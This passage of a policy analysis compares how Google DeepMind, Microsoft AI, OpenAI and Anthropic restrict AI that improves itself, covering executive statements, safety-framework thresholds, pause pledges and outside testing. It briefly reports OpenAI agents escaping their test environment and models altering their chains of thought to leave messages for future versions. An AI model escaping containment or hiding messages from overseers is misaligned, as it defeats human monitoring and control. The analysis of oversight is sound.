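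Under the proposal, developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the review could later become mandatory. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* lists cyberattacks, biological threats and agents' attempts to bypass safety guardrails among the dangers the body would test for, with new tests every quarter. A review before release could catch a dangerous product but would come too late to govern the developer's earlier use of the model in research.

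Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the risks of superintelligence, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi quotes the objection and adds that Hassabis avoided naming the worst risks. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary. Soares's objection is therefore a little too strong, though it is fair to ask what finding would make a slowdown necessary.

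Hassabis had therefore accepted the idea of a coordinated slowdown two months before Amodei's September essay. When the essay appeared, Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times that Amodei's call was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg also said capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Legg expressed some openness to a slowdown but did not commit Google DeepMind to anything, whereas OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

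That same week Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Their opening essay named "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a concern. The institute says its essays should not be read as Google's official view. That disclaimer also covers Genewein's essay and Hassabis's July proposal, which the institute republished. The essays are good evidence of what senior people at Google DeepMind believe, but much weaker evidence of what the company has committed to do.

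### What Google DeepMind has left open

Of these statements, Kavukcuoglu's promise never to give up human supervision completely comes closest to excluding anything. Taken literally, it has no expiry date and rules out full RSI, which by definition involves no people. But like Amodei's rejection of full RSI, it leaves open how little people might do. An outsider could not say that Google had broken the promise without knowing which decisions a person must make. The statements do not specify whether an agent may choose research questions, start a large training run or approve changes to its own successor. Google's published safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, covers AI research more specifically.

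The statements also do not name a condition that would start or lift a restriction. Hassabis proposed a slowdown "if necessary", which would be decided by a standards body that did not exist at the time. He did not say what Google would do before governments created one, or if they never did. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero". A company can put the frontier first and still supervise its research, but in those remarks he did not say which Google would choose if supervision made it slower than its rivals.

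Kavukcuoglu's promise covers more than a review before release would, because it concerns the development of models, which includes research inside the laboratory. It is less clear how far the promise extends beyond Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, left with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims eventually to automate machine-learning research. It plans to use its system first on its own AI designs, with backing and computing power from Google, as Axios reported. Alphabet's venture-capital arm, GV, has co-led a $650 million investment in Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants AI to improve its own code, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. A rule that applied only to Google DeepMind's own staff and agents would not restrict either company, and Google or Alphabet could still benefit from their findings.

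None of this means that Google DeepMind consents to full RSI. A company may have unpublished internal rules, and Hassabis has repeatedly treated loss of control as a serious danger. But outsiders can't check an unpublished rule, and Google could drop it without their knowing.

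## Microsoft AI's refusal of unbounded self-improvement

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now runs Microsoft AI, refuses to build AI that improves without limit. This appears to go further than Kavukcuoglu's promise that Google would keep people supervising AI that improves itself. But on the day Suleyman announced this position, he also said that Microsoft AI was pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI). His refusal therefore rules out only some RSI, and how much depends on what he means by "unbounded".

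### What Suleyman says he will not build

In his essay of 6 November 2025, Suleyman wrote that humanist superintelligence is not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He would rather have several systems that each far exceed people in one field, such as medicine, than one system that beats them at everything. His example was a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases set by a medical journal, while doctors correctly diagnosed about 20% at most.

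Suleyman's case for limits starts from the premise that a superintelligence would probably keep improving after people had built it, because it would have learned how to learn. If the system changed after a safety test, its developers would have to show again that they could control it and that it acted as people intended, and they would have to keep doing so "in perpetuity". Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to this problem. He argued that narrower systems would make it less severe.

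The essay describes the kind of AI that Microsoft AI wants to make but sets no rule for how its staff do research. In a version for Project Syndicate, Suleyman rejected a system that could "endlessly improve and run away with itself". On a podcast, he used the term "the anti-goal" for a superintelligence that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*.

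In January 2026 he added that developers were working in the wrong order and should achieve containment before relying on alignment. Containment is the ability to restrict what an AI system can do and enforce those restrictions. Alignment without enforceable limits, he wrote, amounts to "asking nicely". The attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, supports his point that good behaviour is not enough. It also suggests that containment will be hard to achieve.

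### "We are also pursuing RSI"

Suleyman also spoke to Axios for *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* when the essay came out. Axios noted that one difficulty with his approach was deciding when and how to let AI systems learn on their own. Suleyman replied that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". He called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, though not without constraints.

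According to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, Suleyman told Semafor in another interview that week that humanist superintelligence can't have total autonomy or the capacity to self-improve. Taken literally, a ban on all self-improvement is hard to reconcile with pursuing RSI. But Briefly was paraphrasing him and may have dropped a qualification such as "unbounded".

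The two statements are compatible if he was using RSI in its loose sense. Microsoft AI could let AI help build the next model and still refuse full RSI, in which no people take part. On this reading, his position in November 2025 was close to the current position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use AI to build AI and say they do not want the process to escape human control.

They are also compatible if one was about the finished product and the other about how Microsoft AI makes it. The model customers use might be unable to change itself, even if earlier models wrote most of its code and designed its training. This reading fits even Briefly's paraphrase. But the refusal would then have almost no bearing on automated AI research, since AI could do all the work of building a successor as long as the successor could not rebuild itself after release.

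Suleyman's December interview with Bloomberg (2025) suggests that he objects more to a combination of abilities than to self-improvement alone. He said that setting goals, improving code and acting autonomously raise the risk. He said developers should approach these abilities with caution, more transparency, audits and more government involvement, and should declare how close they are to reaching them. He did not propose a ban, and his advice makes sense only for abilities that a company may go on to develop.

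He has since become stricter about AI's goals. In September 2026 he told the BBC that companies should not design AI that can set its own goals or acquire money and assets, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. He thought such AI would be a "new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources no matter how much it cared about them.

His statements are consistent with one another. Microsoft AI will use AI to improve AI, but it will not build a system that improves itself endlessly, for its own ends and out of human control. An AI research agent working on goals set by people could do most of the work on the next model without coming close to what Microsoft AI refuses to build.

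### Where the bound could lie

A laboratory could bound self-improvement in several ways. The examples below are invented, and none of them is a Microsoft rule.

| What the laboratory bounds | What AI could still do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The field | Get better at diagnosing disease | Get better at AI research in general |
| The parts AI may change | Speed up the code that trains the next model | Change the next model's goals or the monitors that watch it |
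| The number of rounds | Help to build one successor | Let the successor work on the next model before people have tested it |
| The resources | Run small experiments on a fixed compute budget | Start a full-scale training run |

The first bound best fits Suleyman's preference for specialised systems, but it is the easiest to get around, because programming is a field and an AI system that specialises in it can speed up nearly every part of AI research.

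The second resembles Google DeepMind's use of AlphaEvolve, in which engineers choose which program the system may rewrite. It also fits Suleyman's idea of containment, because a laboratory can enforce it by denying an agent access to certain files. Deciding which parts are safe to open up is difficult, because an agent that may edit only the training data can still change the next model's goals.

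An auditor could check the third bound most easily, since training runs and tests leave dated records. It would also directly address the problem Suleyman describes in his essay, that a safety test goes out of date when the system changes. Its strength would depend on how thorough the test between rounds was. The fourth bound is easy to measure but would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The laboratory would have to keep lowering the computing budget to hold progress at the same pace.

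Suleyman does not specify in any of the statements above which of these bounds he has in mind. On the Big Technology Podcast in November 2025, he discussed how self-improving systems might work safely, which again suggests that he expects some to exist. In his essay he asked who should judge whether people might lose control, but did not answer.

His refusal therefore does only moderately well on the first of the six questions. He describes a type of system that Microsoft AI will not build, which is more than a general promise to be careful, but he doesn't name any act that the staff may not carry out. An outsider could be sure that a system was able to "run away with itself" only after it had done so, too late for a rule to help.

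Suleyman has been more precise about another shortcut, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more sophisticated one. According to Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* (June 2026), he does not allow Microsoft to use it, so the company gives up a cheap way to catch up with its rivals. The rule bans a specific act and, as Semafor describes it, has no end date. A rule on self-improvement could take the same form.

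### The promise to stop

Suleyman made his firmest commitment in the Bloomberg interview. He said Microsoft AI would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until the company could "prove that it will remain safe". He thought everybody should agree to this but called it a novel position in the industry.

As written, Suleyman's position is stronger than Amodei's later statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Suleyman requires proof of safety before work continues, so Microsoft AI could not carry on while nobody knew whether a system was safe. Anthropic could, because Amodei's statement lets work continue until the company finds a reason to stop.

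Suleyman had written a month earlier that nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence that keeps improving. If he was right, nobody could yet meet his condition, and his promise already required Microsoft AI to avoid working on any system with the potential to run away. The promise then depends on who decides which systems have that potential, and he named no test and no outside judge. The limit is conditional, but Microsoft AI appears to decide both when it applies and when the company has met the condition for lifting it.

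Suleyman also made a weaker version of the promise in the interview. When Bloomberg asked whether Microsoft AI would hold back the release of a superintelligence until the company was confident it could control it, he said he thought that was right and called containment and alignment "red lines". This version applies only to release, whereas his earlier statement about not continuing to "develop" such a system also applies to work inside the laboratory.

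When he made the promise, Suleyman saw no sign that AI systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously. He expected these abilities to emerge within five or perhaps ten years. But nine months later, he discussed on CNBC evidence that OpenAI's models had altered their own chains of thought to leave messages for future versions of themselves. He called this "a pretty serious situation" and said the resulting debate about a slowdown was responsible, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

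*Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reported that by late November 2026 he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. His tone had changed markedly from a year before, when he told Axios that Microsoft AI should be pursuing RSI. Both remarks can be sincere, since he had said from the start that self-improvement raised the risk. But Microsoft AI's researchers can't tell from a warning about the capability whether they should stop working on it.

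Suleyman has proposed that companies declare how close they are to the three dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures of roughly this kind about their use of AI in research, though they largely measured themselves. If Microsoft AI published similar figures and set a level at which work must stop, outsiders could judge whether his promise had come into force.

He has also called on laboratories to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. In the same interview (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), he would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any coming safety pact. He was also cautious about Amodei's embedded evaluators, saying that companies would first have to find a neutral third party, agree on what the evaluators would do and when they would start, and settle the details with regulators. These are real difficulties, but Anthropic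 and OpenAI had committed to the idea before resolving them.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI had a chance to turn these promises into rules with its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier. The 37-page draft sets out how the division wants its models to behave. According to Herrera, it centres on human primacy and control, with a set of constraints and a clear chain of command that determines whose instructions a model should follow.

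The draft accepts that keeping control may mean giving up some generality, autonomy or capability. "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control," Suleyman wrote, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*. This concession matters for a company that sells AI agents, because an agent that can do more by itself saves its user more time.

The passages Tom's Guide quotes from the code and its accompanying material contain no rule on self-improvement. The closest its summary comes is a commitment not to rush to build a superintelligence that could get around Microsoft's safeguards. If the summary is accurate, that commitment is more about timing than about setting a limit, since a company that promises not to rush may still build one later.

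A rule about how models behave is also different from a rule about how a company does research. If researchers at Microsoft AI ask a model to design the training of its successor, a perfectly obedient model does the work, because the chain of command requires it to follow legitimate instructions. Its obedience makes it a safer research assistant, because it is less likely to pursue aims of its own. But obedience does not reduce how much research the company hands over to models, and managers may well hand over more to a model they trust.

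A rule to limit automated research would have to bind the people who give the instructions. It could list decisions that managers may not delegate, or checks that they must carry out before a new model is used in the research. A code of conduct for models could also help. For example, each model could be trained to refuse to change its own training without permission, though that permission would still come from the company.

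The code is also weaker for now because it is still a draft. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) presents it as a public consultation. The division had not trained its current models on the draft and planned to produce a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide training from 2027. The September text is therefore evidence of what Microsoft AI intends, but not of how its existing models behave.

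Much of Suleyman's public argument that autumn concerned another threat to human control. He published an essay criticising Anthropic for training Claude on the idea that it might be conscious. In Reuters' *Microsoft AI chief says Claude training risks making AI harder to control* (2026), he said that teaching a model that it might deserve welfare would make it "a lot harder to turn it off". Knudsen's *Microsofts KI-sjef* (2026), a November interview about where the limit for AI development should lie, likewise opened with Suleyman's fear that AI could become conscious.

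This argument is part of his pro-human claim. It could matter to automated research, since people must be able to shut down an AI that goes wrong while doing research. But it does not limit self-improvement, because a model that has never learned to talk about its feelings can still design a more capable successor.

### One division of a company that owns part of OpenAI

The third question is whether a rule covers research and how much of the company it binds. Suleyman's promise to stop covers development, so on paper it applies to research. It is much less clear how much of Microsoft it binds. He wrote his essay on behalf of Microsoft AI and its Superintelligence Team, and the code applies to "MAI models", which his division makes. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets the company-wide rules on dangerous capabilities.

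The larger gap is Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Until October 2025, their contract prevented Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. The revised agreement removed that restriction, gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, and extended its access to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now in a "best-of-both environment", free to pursue its own superintelligence while working closely with OpenAI.

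That freedom limits what his refusal can achieve. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI's agents discovered a much better way to train models, Microsoft's stake would probably become more valuable, and Microsoft might gain the use of the resulting models or even the method, depending on what the agreement covers. Microsoft AI could then keep its promise in full and still benefit from research done under looser rules.

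Suleyman can reasonably answer that he does not run OpenAI. Microsoft owns only 27% of it, and an essay by the head of one Microsoft division can't be expected to bind a separate company. But Microsoft decides which models it sells and hosts. By early 2026 its data centres were also hosting models from xAI, Meta and Mistral, The News International reports. Microsoft could require its suppliers to meet conditions on self-improvement, or decline to use models produced by unsupervised AI research. Suleyman's statements contain no such requirement.

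A similar gap exists inside Microsoft. Some employees used Anthropic's Claude Code until Microsoft told several divisions it would cut off access. Semafor's sources attributed this to cost and to Microsoft's wish to improve its own coding tool. A rule about what MAI models may do would not restrict staff who used another company's model for AI research. To cover automated research, a rule would have to apply whichever model did the work.

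### What the refusal costs

Microsoft AI gave up little by refusing to let a frontier model improve itself, because its superintelligence team had no frontier model when Suleyman announced the position. He told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models. Fortune reported his view that it would take several years for Microsoft to be fully on the path to the frontier.

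The gap has since narrowed. In June 2026 Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. He was judging Microsoft's own models, so his estimate calls for some caution. Also, if METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, the same lag in months now leaves a company about twice as far behind Anthropic in capability. Microsoft has kept releasing models, including several in November, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*.

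However, not every limit is easy for a company that is behind to accept. If the leaders' advantage compounds, a strict bound could hurt Microsoft AI more than its rivals in the long run, because it might never catch up. Suleyman acknowledges in his essay that less safe approaches might develop faster and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. When he told Axios that Microsoft AI should pursue RSI because it would bring performance gains, he was declining to accept the full competitive disadvantage of staying out.

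### What the sceptics get right

A sceptic can argue that Suleyman has refused something that none of his main rivals says it wants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to keep people in control. Suleyman told Bloomberg that everybody in the industry was committed to the survival of the species, and nine months later he told Reuters that "we're all focused on the same aim" of controlling a superintelligence. If every company could make the same refusal without cancelling a project, it does little to set Microsoft AI apart.

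Microsoft AI's general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and its agentic coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, also fit his preference for specialised systems less well than his medical example does. Both are sensible products for a software company, but they have the capabilities that its competitors use to automate AI research. A focus on particular fields therefore does not by itself keep Microsoft AI away from self-improvement.

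Abhijith makes a different criticism, that Suleyman warns about AI while Microsoft races to develop frontier models and puts AI agents on people's Windows computers. The point about Windows is less convincing, because an agent that fills in forms is not designing a new model, and Suleyman told Bloomberg that an experimental feature of this kind would always ask permission before its next action. That requirement clearly limits the agent's autonomy, but it would be hard to keep in a research laboratory, where much of an agent's value comes from working unsupervised for hours.

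In Suleyman's defence, he took his position early and was open about its limits. About a year before Amodei called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised", Suleyman described the system he did not want and said developers should have to prove safety. He also told a reporter that he was pursuing RSI, when it would have been easier to let readers assume he wasn't.

An early refusal can be useful even if the company gives up nothing at first. Sekhon's remarks about Google's industry show how hard it may be to accept a limit once investors are counting on self-improvement. A company that is still catching up can adopt one before its revenue depends on breaking it. But "unbounded" is too vague for a rule that has to hold under that pressure. The revised code is an obvious place for Microsoft AI to add a clearer limit. It could state that no AI system may start training a successor without a named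 person's approval, or that no new model may work on the next one until outsiders have tested it.

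## What the companies' safety frameworks require as AI research is automated

All four companies have company-wide safety frameworks, so Microsoft could set a clearer limit on self-improvement in its framework without Suleyman's Code of Conduct. An executive can leave "unbounded" undefined in a speech, but a framework has to specify a level of ability and the consequence of reaching it. For automated research, that level is the AI research threshold, at which a model's ability to do or speed up AI research triggers safeguards or a halt.

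OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, is the oldest of the four documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Microsoft's current Frontier Governance Framework dates from the same month. Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026.

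| Company | AI research threshold | How the company measures it | What must happen | Who decides | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Automated tests, deeper study if needed, then an overall judgement | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Outside testers, when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it |
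| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of research | An estimate of the lasting speed-up that AI has caused | Planned: better protection against theft and monitoring of all internal AI development. No automatic pause | Anthropic | METR, on terms agreed with Anthropic |
| Google | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: a model can replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tests of the model and evidence of Google's own speed-up | Stronger security, and an accepted safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An unnamed "governance function" | Outsiders, where Google thinks it appropriate |
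| Microsoft | High: a model does several days' general work alone, or most coding at expert level. Critical: it fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost and greatly speeds it up | Benchmarks, then deeper tests of models that do well on them | Review and safeguards before deployment. A pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Executive Officers or their delegates | Qualified third parties that Microsoft chooses |

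Some of these thresholds measure speed and others measure independence. A company could double its pace of research while people still made every important decision. Google's automation level depends on whether AI could replace a whole team, regardless of speed. Either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level, while Microsoft's requires both full automation and a major acceleration. A model that did 95% of a laboratory's research at ten times the old speed would almost certainly be High under Microsoft's wording, but not Critical.

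### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's example of the accelerated pace is a generation of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in four weeks. That implies about 20 weeks for the same progress at the 2024 pace. Fixing the baseline in 2024 is sensible because a baseline updated each year would rise as research sped up.

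Read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written down what safeguards would be adequate, although another part of the framework requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk during development. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined the Critical standard or explained how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from systems that already beat people at narrow tasks.

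The same clause applies to cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model the following month. Reaching or nearly reaching a Critical level therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release.

Google's framework deals more directly with how a company uses a model in its own research. Once a model reaches either of Google's research thresholds, the company must accept a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use, such as automating machine-learning research. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a company has reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

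However, Google does not require the safety case for "further development", so it could keep training a model before finishing the safety case for using that model in research. The distinction between developing and using a model would also be hard to apply to the models Hassabis has described, which keep learning after training, because using such a model would develop it further.

Google must also protect the model from theft. At the acceleration level, it recommends security that stops any one person from gaining access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. At the automation level, it recommends isolating the weights further, but adds that the whole industry would have to do the same. Google can also decide that weaker security is adequate.

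Microsoft makes the broadest promise to pause. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will stop both development and deployment until it can. The promise covers research and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for "loss of control", its category for models that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. Suleyman has stressed this danger more than any other, but in its framework, Microsoft says only that it is still researching how to test for it.

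Microsoft's framework also has gaps in what it covers. At the High level, Microsoft restricts access to the weights of its most capable models, but exempts core research, safety and security teams. The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft's researchers could therefore automate their work with an unmodified Claude or OpenAI model without triggering any of the framework's thresholds.

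The other frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Google can judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, which is an easier condition to meet than OpenAI's. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the risk from tools already available.

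This is reasonable for some dangers. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, withholding a similar one achieves less. It makes less sense for automated research, where one company's loss of control over its agents is no less dangerous because a competitor has lost control too.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy had a simpler rule. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable at each. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

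In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could make models improve dramatically faster. Anthropic also added detail on the safeguards each level required. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have stopped training more powerful models if a model reached either level before its safeguards were ready.

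Version 3.0 removed that consequence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer pause or delay models even when their development had outpaced its safety measures.

Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said that the old policy had led it to develop better safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that laws in California and New York later adopted. But the policy's thresholds had been less decisive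 than the company had hoped, and had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, a binary rule forces the company to pause on weak evidence or wait for proof that may never come. That is a good reason to redesign the rule, but it does not justify removing the pause altogether. Anthropic could have kept the pause for clear cases, or let an outside body decide the doubtful ones.

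The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and the pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. If a company drops a promise as soon as competition makes it hard to keep, the promise gives the public little protection when they need it most.

The change also reduced some people's trust in Anthropic. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company "to a mast" and was a much firmer commitment than any vague promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Zvi concludes that Anthropic now relies on arguments it finds reasonable itself when deciding whether the benefits of releasing a model exceed the risks.

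Anthropic still has a threshold and useful plans to prepare for it, but it has no rule about what to do if the preparation is late.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is also rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026). OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, so the rewrite was late or nearly late.

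OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its framework by the end of November, so the April 2025 version remains the one to judge. It has published parts of what could replace that version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

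OpenAI went further on 28 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

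A safety case for each training run would fill a gap in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI mostly tests models before deploying them, including important agents that it deploys only internally, and it requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the Critical level. The safety case would come earlier and wouldn't depend on the model reaching a threshold. For example, before an agent had the chance to escape from its test environment, the company would have to explain how it would notice an escape.

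The proposal covers reinforcement learning but leaves out much other AI research, such as designing the pretraining of the next model, which an agent may also help with. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that new abilities make AI harder to predict than an aircraft, but it has begun to apply the idea internally. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research job in which an agent generates output had to have an approved safety case. The requirement's effect will depend on who approves the cases and how often they reject them.

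OpenAI took up thresholds again on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes industry-wide limits on superintelligence. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This threshold suits automated research well, since Pachocki had warned that monitoring was getting harder as models improved.

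The proposed measure of capability is less suitable. Alongside other tests, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Training a model to reason and use tools could make it a much better researcher while barely changing its perplexity. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and that the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved.

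### The research intern and the "High" threshold

The research intern that OpenAI announced in September does well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI defines a model as High in self-improvement if its impact equals that of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Both are capable assistants, so a company that has the intern may already have reached High.

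A model can qualify as an intern without reaching High, because OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can do and High by how much a model helps the whole research staff. A model that sometimes completes a three-day task would qualify as an intern, but it would do little for the staff as a whole if most researchers found it too unreliable to use. As the name suggests, an intern is also junior to a mid-career engineer.

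OpenAI's own figures suggest the gap is small. Its researchers use several agents each on average, and in October the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If three agents attempted the same task and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 73% of the time. The real figure would be lower because agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same places. Somebody would also have to work out which attempt had succeeded. Even so, repeated attempts could make up for much of an intern's lack of experience.

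The Random Archivist's report that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High is consistent with this. A High model in November could plausibly follow an AI intern in September. A company would be much harder to believe if it advertised its AI interns for years while insisting that they had not yet helped its staff as much as a good assistant would.

OpenAI gains publicity when it announces an intern but takes on obligations when it declares a model High, so it has a reason to apply the first label more readily than the second. The obligations are light, though. The only safeguard the framework lists for a High level of self-improvement is stronger security. OpenAI says it also needs to have made significant progress on safety research and operations by then, but doesn't say how much. Neither label requires OpenAI to use the model less in research.

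Microsoft's framework rates a model High if it can do several days of general work alone and correct complex errors. Microsoft must then review the model and apply further safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's intern might face more scrutiny under this framework, but it would probably fall below this threshold too, since it works under human direction.

### Who decides and who can check

On the fourth of the six questions, all four companies are alike in leaving the final decision to people inside.

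OpenAI describes the process in the most detail. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model if OpenAI judges that outside testing is warranted and a suitable tester is available. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two.

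OpenAI has since agreed to give outsiders more access to its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to material such as unfinished models, source code and training data. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These checks address the danger of losing control of AI. But as ITPro describes them, none is designed to establish whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold, so OpenAI would still make that judgement itself.

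Anthropic has allowed the most relevant outside checks: METR's estimate of its acceleration and METR's review of its risk report. Outsiders can learn a lot when Anthropic and METR disagree, as they did about the early-warning threshold, but METR has no power to settle the disagreement.

Google gives outsiders less information. It leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is, and its framework's section on governance is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a serious public danger that the company has not dealt with, but Google would decide whether the danger met that description. Much of its evidence on automated research also concerns its own rate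 of progress, which outsiders can't see.

At Microsoft, Executive Officers or their delegates approve models for deployment, and internal audit and the board oversee the process. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports agreements with the American and British government AI institutes, which will help examine unexpected behaviour, misuse and failures. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* also describes an alliance with 18 universities to search for risks. These are useful checks on a finished model, but it is not clear that any of them would show how much of its own research Microsoft had automated.

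### What a doubling means

The fifth question is whether these rules make the companies give anything up, and the answer depends on how close they are to their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to express as a number. It is a doubling, which counts only if it lasts and AI caused it.

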